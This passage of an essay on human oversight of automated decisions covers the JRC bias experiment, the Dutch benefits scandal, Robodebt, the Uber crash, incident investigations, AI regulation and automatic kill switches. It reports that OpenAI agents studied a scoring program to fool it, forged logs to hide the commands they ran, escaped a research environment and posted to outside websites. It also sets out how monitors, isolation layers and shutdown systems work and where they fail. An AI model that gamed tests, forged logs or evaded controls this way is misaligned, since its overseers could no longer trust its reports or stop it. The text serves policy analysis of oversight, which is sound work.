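The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

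The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play job and loan applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also received a sum of money that grew, and decided how much of it to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model to predict who would do well. Both used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered their accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

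Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but bias by nationality remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians, even though they had been warned and were free to overrule the model.

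The professionals often did not follow the AI's advice, though. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

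Because the professionals followed the generic model so loosely, their choices were probably less biased than its recommendations. But choosing at random would also have reduced the bias. Reviewers are useful as a safeguard only if they reject discriminatory advice more often than fair advice, and these reviewers did not. Their own preferences for a gender or nationality influenced their choices about as much with either model as with none.

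In a smaller American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI models, some of which preferred candidates of a particular race. People with a biased model favoured the same candidates as the model up to 90% of the time, while people with no AI or an unbiased one chose all groups at equal rates. The experiments differed in their participants, tasks and presentation of the advice, so it is hard to say why one group relied on the AI so much more. In both, a biased model shifted people's choices towards its bias.

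The stakes in the European experiment were low. The professionals earned a few euros, no applicant lost a real job, and adding up numbers only crudely resembles real work. The payments also rewarded picking high performers, not fairness, though this may be realistic. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They may have had the authority to prevent discrimination without seeing that as a goal.

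The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), claims to refute the assumption that human oversight automatically counteracts AI bias. One experiment is enough to do that, but not to show that oversight never helps. The report recommends monitoring final decisions for bias and giving decision-makers data about their own decisions. This makes sense because a reviewer may have good reasons for rejecting one woman's application, and only a comparison of many decisions can reveal a pattern. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which people check individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they look at many outputs together and change the system. A law that provides only for a reviewer of individual cases omits systemic oversight.

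### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to estimate which claims for childcare benefit were likely to be wrong or fraudulent. One factor was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The claims with the highest risk scores went to an official for manual review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no information about why a claim had scored high.

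The official could look for mistakes in the file but could not tell whether the model had flagged the claim because of a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport. Knowing that a claim had been rated high-risk also gave the official a reason to search harder and so find more small mistakes, each of which could make the model appear to have been right. The review was therefore nominal in the sense used earlier, because a person looked at every flagged claim but lacked the information to judge whether the flag was justified.

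The model was only one cause of the scandal. Fraud teams also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency. Under the tax authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs could lose the entire benefit and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. Better-informed reviewers might have prevented some unfair investigations, but they could not have changed that rule.

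For many years, appeals did not protect the parents either. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed more lenient treatment. By then the tax authority had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or ordered them to repay large sums, and many had fallen deep into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

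Read literally, Article 22 of the GDPR would have offered little protection against the model, because an official reviewed the claims it selected. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act address the problem more directly. The Act classifies systems that decide who qualifies for essential public benefits as high-risk, and officials can hardly interpret an output correctly if they see only a high score. A provider could respond by displaying the main reasons for each score, and seeing "nationality" among them might have alarmed someone. But the display would have made no difference if the official accepted nationality as a normal risk factor.

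### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which expanded the government's checks for welfare overpayments from 2015, largely lacked human reviewers. Recipients reported their income every two weeks, and the tax office had a record of their annual income. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the 26 fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported.

This calculation fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then spends the other half unemployed and claiming benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. They therefore appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights in which they earned nothing.

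Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for wage records before claiming that anyone owed money. Robodebt removed most of this work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. The department went from handling about 20,000 cases a year by hand to sending about 20,000 letters a week by late 2016.

Some people appealed and won. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where decisions are public. It accepted the results for those individuals and kept using the method for everyone else. The lower level's rulings were not normally published, so other recipients and their lawyers had little chance of learning about them.

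The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had already advised the department in 2014 that this use of averaging did not comply with the law. The government did not concede a test case until November 2019. A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

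Missing review and nominal oversight need different remedies. A law requiring a human decision would have forced the Australian government to put officials back into the process, or at least to explain why it hadn't. Officials were already part of the Dutch process, but they lacked information. Members of the Australian tribunal understood the flaw and could cancel a debt, but nobody had to apply their reasoning to other cases. An appeals system can prevent large-scale harm only if an agency must either appeal a ruling that its method is unlawful or change the method.

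Robodebt also shows a limit of laws written specifically for AI. The scheme divided a year's income by 26, which is a rule written by people, and the AI Act is not meant to cover software that only follows such rules. If a European government ran the same scheme, Article 22 of the GDPR would be more relevant, because it applies to automated decisions however simple the method.

### The moral crumple zone

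*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes accidents in which blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the damage and protects the system and the company behind it.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

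The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and lost track of where she was heading each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The car detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Vasquez received a warning 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

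Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the drive and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The investigators also blamed Uber. The company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and some months earlier had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera faced the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The investigators criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. They also found that the state of Arizona had not sufficiently supervised tests of self-driving cars.

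The criminal case was much narrower. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits Elish's description imperfectly. She had more control than the Dutch officials, because she could see the road and had a working brake, and she broke a clear rule by using her phone. But her fault does not reduce Uber's, since Uber had her spend hours watching a car that seldom needed her, a task people are known to do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. The case fits Elish's idea best in its outcome, because only Vasquez was convicted, although Uber had made most of the decisions that left the car dependent on one person's attention.

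Article 26 of the AI Act could create more people in this position, because it requires deployers to assign oversight to particular people, whom they can name after an accident. The logs that deployers must keep may show what the system did and when, which could help a reviewer who had no real chance to intervene. But reviewers may also need to show that they had only 15 seconds per case, or that a manager had told them to stop overriding the system, and automatically generated logs are unlikely to record either.

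## Whether regulators, auditors and outside investigators can check and enforce

Logs rarely record what a manager told a reviewer, so after an accident somebody has to ask, preferably someone who does not work for the company. An outside investigator who wants to know why the hospital's agent could copy patient records all night needs access to the logs and the staff, enough skill to understand both, and no reason to please the hospital. The investigator also needs legal power to get answers from an unwilling hospital or make it change anything, and has to work quickly because the agent may be back in service next week. Few of the bodies that check AI developers meet all five requirements.

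### What METR and Redwood could examine

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is a useful case because METR published the terms of the investigation as well as the findings. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation. OpenAI set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, and requested one of the questions, whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

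METR had recently explained what a full investigation would require (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR's terms at OpenAI fell well short of those requirements.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research prototype behind about 95% of the agents |
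| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

OpenAI said that its own researchers could not run the prototype either.

Even so, the investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts of the attack had said they were stealing the answers to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that they had identified as impossible. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack.

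They could not establish how the model came to behave this way, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

The investigators' access improved during the work. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could miss agents that helped the attack without breaking into anything. After the investigators described such gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The prospect of a published list of limitations apparently gave the investigators some influence, though OpenAI could have refused.

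### Reading a thousand transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the three investigators could not read them all. They had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. METR reports that the agents made errors the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

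The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer would have had no connection to the attack, but OpenAI would have had to show confidential records to a competitor. METR considers that the work would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available.

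The records were also flawed. They lacked times for individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct, and parts were missing where an agent's environment had restarted. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had tampered with the log so that it showed one command while the agent ran another. These forgeries were all small tests and easy to spot, but METR cannot rule out subtler ones.

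### How independent the investigation was

METR took no payment apart from the credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. It also removed some details of how it had trained the prototype. The investigators kept the right to say whether a removal mattered, and they state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where the report notes it.

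A less visible pressure came from METR's need for good relations with the companies it examines. METR explains in a footnote that the investigators worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the concern. But the problem is real, because investigators who need a company's invitation have a reason to avoid displeasing it.

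The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the fatal Uber crash, decides what to examine, can compel companies to produce records and witnesses, and does not need their permission to publish. These powers allowed it to criticise Uber's supervision of its drivers and the state of Arizona as well as the car. An investigation on METR's terms might have covered only the software. By the standards of an accident investigation, the work at OpenAI was incomplete because it did not examine the organisation.

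The board relies on the companies involved for much of its technical knowledge, and nobody has to follow its recommendations. It took 20 months to publish its findings on the Uber crash, whereas METR published 44 days after the attack ended. At the pace of AI development, a report after 20 months would describe systems that nobody uses any more. METR suggests starting with a narrow investigation that gives the public basic facts, and letting the deeper one take longer.

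### Who decides which incidents become public

Outsiders can investigate only the incidents they know about. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

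OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, a developer reports a serious security breach to the authorities within five days and serious harm to people's health, rights or property within 15. The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category. A report to the authorities might not have become public anyway.

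On 16 September OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing safety incidents, together with six more incidents. Under the rules, as described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve another company, take longer, but OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating.

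These targets would be a clear improvement. One of the six incidents had happened the previous October, 11 months before anyone outside heard of it. But an attack on another company would normally go on the slowest track, so the public may wait longest to hear about the most important incidents. Some delay is reasonable because the victim may need time to repair the flaw before criminals read about it.

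The weaker part of the rules is that OpenAI's own staff decide whether a case qualifies and how much investigation it needs. An employee they overrule can appeal to senior leadership, but if Reuters is right about the wiki case, senior leaders already knew about it and kept quiet. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had acted voluntarily because the industry has no common disclosure standard.

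Without a common standard, the published numbers are also hard to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions at several developers, according to The Decoder. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents at OpenAI alone that he said showed a loss of control, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI may have more incidents than its rivals, or it may have looked harder and published more. If regulators treat a high count as a sign of guilt, developers will report fewer incidents.

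### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the multi-task models that underlie most chatbots and agents. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also cut off a model's access to the EU market and interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). METR needed OpenAI's consent to interview its staff.

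The largest possible fine equals about 11 days of a company's worldwide sales. A developer in a close race might accept that risk for an earlier release, especially if it thinks a fine is unlikely. Losing the European market for several months would cost far more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent, if companies believe the Commission would use it.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though others date them to 29 August. One group of requests covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October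 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed to the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. So nearly five months after the attack, the Commission had announced no findings or fines. In the meantime, OpenAI had paused and resumed training twice and released a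 more capable model.

Part of the delay may come from the law rather than the Office. The AI Act generally exempts tests that a developer runs before releasing a model, and the attack began in such a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that calls this a murky area for enforcement. Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument seems reasonable, because a real company was harmed whatever stage the model was at, but no court has tested it.

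Staffing is the other constraint. The unit that supervises the most capable models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Other counts range from 35 to about 40, and AP reports 38 additional staff, who may be the same people counted differently. The whole Office employs about 145 people, most of whom do other work, and its fixed salaries compete poorly with AI companies' pay, according to the Swedish outlet Dagens PS in *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to the Croatian site tportal in *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

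If the unit had only ten developers to supervise, it could assign fewer than four people to each, including its lawyers and managers. A panel of 60 independent experts and a scientific adviser from the University of Oxford support it, and employees and customers can report suspected violations through new online tools, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). Whistleblowers may be the best source for a small office, since they already know which documents the office should ask for.

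Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reports. But the companies seem to take the Office seriously. The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies told them about the summer's incidents before telling the public.

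### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the EU's unit but much less power. The government founded it in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and by 2025 it employed more than 100 technical specialists. It tests new models by agreement with their developers. It was not set up as a regulator, so it had no right to demand access to a model, block a release or fine anyone.

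The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that develops technical standards. It too was set up to work with developers through voluntary agreements, but on a much smaller budget. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024.

One advantage of cooperation is that a developer may show more to a tester who cannot punish it, and may do so before a release, when the findings are most useful. But neither institute's founding arrangement gave it a way to insist if a developer disagreed with the findings or had no time for the tests. The EU had the legal power but was still looking for staff, while Britain already had many of the people an enforcement body would need.

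### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size.

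Most of the law's incident categories require a death or an injury. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue at length over whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. The agents' conduct was serious, but the law's drafters, like those of the European code, had not quite anticipated it.

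SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but it does not require an outside audit and lets the developer decide how much the assessors do. Illinois's SB 315 does impose auditing duties. An auditor can compare a company's published plan with what its staff do, and could have noticed, for example, that OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on its hacking tests. What an auditor notices depends on how much the company has to show, and on who chooses and pays the auditor. An audit provides little assurance if the company can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

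California also sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, Bonta cited the attack on Hugging Face and accused the company of having a culture that puts growth above safety. The state can normally demand internal messages and question employees under oath in a lawsuit, so this one may show how OpenAI's managers reacted to the warnings of May and June, which METR's terms left out. But lawsuits are slow, and if the parties settle, much of the evidence may never become public.

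At the federal level, the United States has only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump presented an accord that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Each company still chooses its auditor and negotiates the auditor's access. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company wants mandatory national safety rules and will support state laws until Congress passes such rules.

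### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By December both companies had signed up evaluators, on different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
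| Access | About the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| What employees say | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

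UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the terms at Anthropic, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes those at OpenAI. Both evaluators may tell readers when a removal has weakened their conclusions.

OpenAI also signed agreements with three other organisations on 16 November. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, because none of them gets as much access as an employee. OpenAI describes the arrangement as a first phase.

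The rule about employees' statements could matter a great deal. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager overruled an alert, there may be no document to confirm it, in which case OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish the claim. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC reports that two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

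Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic has since set up three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest. The conditions for that level exclude evaluators that hold shares in Anthropic or take funding from it, according to the Italian site Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

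Few organisations can do this work, and a non-profit that refuses the companies' money must find funding elsewhere. METR investigated OpenAI's incident, has started investigating Anthropic's, has researchers inside one company and assessments under way at the other, and gives technical support to the EU AI Office. It may do all of this well, but if it has a blind spot or falls out with a developer, few others could take its place.

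### More staff or better tools

Hiring more staff or making each check quicker could remedy the shortage. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, points out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

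A hypothetical workload helps to compare the two. Suppose ten developers each release four major models a year, and reviewing each model's safety case takes four person-months, about as long as one round of comments took in the DeepMind review. Suppose 80 incidents a year also take two person-months each. The total is 320 person-months, or about 27 people working full time. A unit of 36 could just manage this if hardly anyone did anything else. If the number of models and incidents doubled, the work would require 53 people.

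If reviewers spend half their time reading records and a tool makes that reading ten times as fast, each case would take 55% as long as before. The original workload would then need 15 people and the doubled workload 29. Even a tool that made reading instant would only halve the work, because people would still have to question staff, weigh the evidence and defend decisions in court.

The saving would be smaller if people had to check the tool's work. In METR's case, AI made the investigation possible but left METR less sure of the results. A regulator could find out how far to trust such a tool by testing it on transcripts with planted misbehaviour.

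Better record-keeping seems to be the easiest improvement. The investigators at OpenAI spent part of their six days working out when events had happened. Developers could automatically record the time of every action and store the log where agents cannot alter it. Regulators could require this without hiring anyone.

However, no log would show why the responders gave the advice of 27 June. Someone has to ask them, and that person needs the authority to get an answer and the right to publish it.

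## Safeguards that act without a person

There is a strong case for safeguards that act by themselves. If the alert of 27 June had stopped the run automatically, nobody would need to ask the responders why they let it continue. People tire, fall behind when alerts arrive in bursts, and may hesitate to order a stop that is likely to look unnecessary, for instance because they worry about a bonus. Software does not tire or hesitate for such reasons. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

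The strongest argument for automatic safeguards is speed. An agent that takes one action every five seconds could have taken about 4,000 actions on 19 July between the alert and the moment responders began stopping the runs. It could take seven in 35 seconds, the delay OpenAI now quotes for its fastest stop. Training could not make people that fast. On this view, a company should specify what is unacceptable, let software enforce it, and leave people the questions that are not urgent.

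### Filters, isolation and shutdown

A filter acts when a classifier scores a request or reply above a set threshold. According to SC Media, OpenAI may then block the output, send the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement. Blocking and rerouting don't require a person, but enforcement, which can end in a ban, may depend on human reviewers.

Isolation limits an agent's network connections to approved destinations, whatever the agent is trying to do, so it doesn't depend on recognising harm. After July, OpenAI began requiring high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one. It also added two separate layers of network controls around them, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster of machines. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network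 boundary.

Two layers of safeguards help a great deal if they fail for different reasons. If each fails in one attack in 100, independently, both fail in one attack in 10,000. But if one attack in 1,000 uses a shared weak point that defeats both, the combined failure rate rises to about 11 in 10,000, and improving either layer alone hardly changes it. OpenAI's package service was such a weak point, because many supposedly separate environments relied on it.

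Automatic shutdown stops a job that is already running. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the system OpenAI uses for this in research. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a stop.

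The research program may keep running after the kill switch is triggered, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, but it gets nothing more from the model. The kill switch therefore works even if the researcher's code is faulty. It does not undo what an agent has already started, so a script the agent launched on somebody else's server would keep running.

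The 35-second delay occurs because the engine stores permissions briefly instead of checking every request afresh. OpenAI's *Control Room* measures this delay from the decision to intervene, which comes after detection. In September the monitors took up to 15 minutes to flag the escape. If they had ordered a stop at that point, the whole process would have taken up to 15 minutes and 35 seconds. Eliminating the 35-second delay, as OpenAI plans to do, would have shortened that maximum by less than 4%.

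### When nobody answers the page

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts works only if someone is available to follow it. In its August technical report, OpenAI said it was building a way to terminate evaluations if paged staff did not respond within a short time. Trains have long had a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a pedal or handle.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* describes a letter of 2 September in which OpenAI told members of Congress that it eventually wants its monitors to shut down activity without a human decision when they detect a serious enough problem. By November it had at least one such rule. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

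| Arrangement | While a responder investigates | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | The run continues | The run continues |
| 30-minute rule | The run continues for up to 30 minutes | The run continues, because a person has to pause it |
| Stop after an unanswered page | The run continues | Software ends the run after a short wait |
| Immediate automatic pause | The run is already paused | The run stays paused |

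With an immediate pause, the responder still exercises judgement, but does so after the stop, when there is time to read the logs and ask a colleague. The pause also reverses the social pressure, since the responder no longer has to interrupt anyone's work, only decide whether to let it resume.

The cost of false stops depends on whether a stop is reversible. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a month, ten of them dangerous, and its monitor catches nine of these and wrongly flags 50 others. If each automatic stop destroys $20,000 of work, the false stops cost $1 million a month, compared with $10,000 if each stop only pauses the job for 20 minutes at a cost of $200. With pauses, the company can afford to make the monitor more sensitive.

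Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI is connecting some security detections to limited automatic responses while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. This is sensible when stopping a system would itself cause harm. Stopping the hospital's agent would also take down the appointment system, and an aircraft cannot be paused in flight.

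US politicians want a way to shut down AI models even if the developer is unwilling. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. The bill was still pending in the House of Representatives in September. It would ensure that a shutdown mechanism exists, but officials would still have to learn of the danger in time to use it.

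### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. Producing X-rays required a far stronger electron beam, which had to strike a metal target before it reached the patient. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient could receive about a hundred times the intended dose. AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented this. AECL left most of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the settings.

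In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software registered the change in one place but not in another, and the machine fired the strong beam without the target. It then paused automatically and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the dose had been too low. Operators saw such messages often, and most had nothing to do with patients' safety. The operator pressed the one key needed to resume treatment, and the patient received a second overdose.

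Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 contained the same programming error. Students at the University of Chicago blew the fuses on a Therac-20 by entering unusual settings, but the hardware kept the beam from harming anyone. This is good evidence for the technical position, because a simple device stopped a dangerous fault that nobody had noticed or understood, whereas an alarm and an attentive operator did not.

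The case also shows why the interlock disappeared. It left no record of the accidents it prevented, so the Therac-20's good safety record looked like evidence that the software was safe. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, the company blamed a switch, changed it, and claimed this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. More overdoses followed, and AECL eventually added independent hardware protection under pressure from regulators and users.

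So automatic protection worked while it was in place, but people decided whether to keep it, and they had poor information about what the protection was doing. The automatic pause at Tyler did stop the machine, but AECL had made it so easy to override that it protected the patient no better than an alarm.

### Two sets of instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision warning system that works independently of air traffic control. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS computers coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

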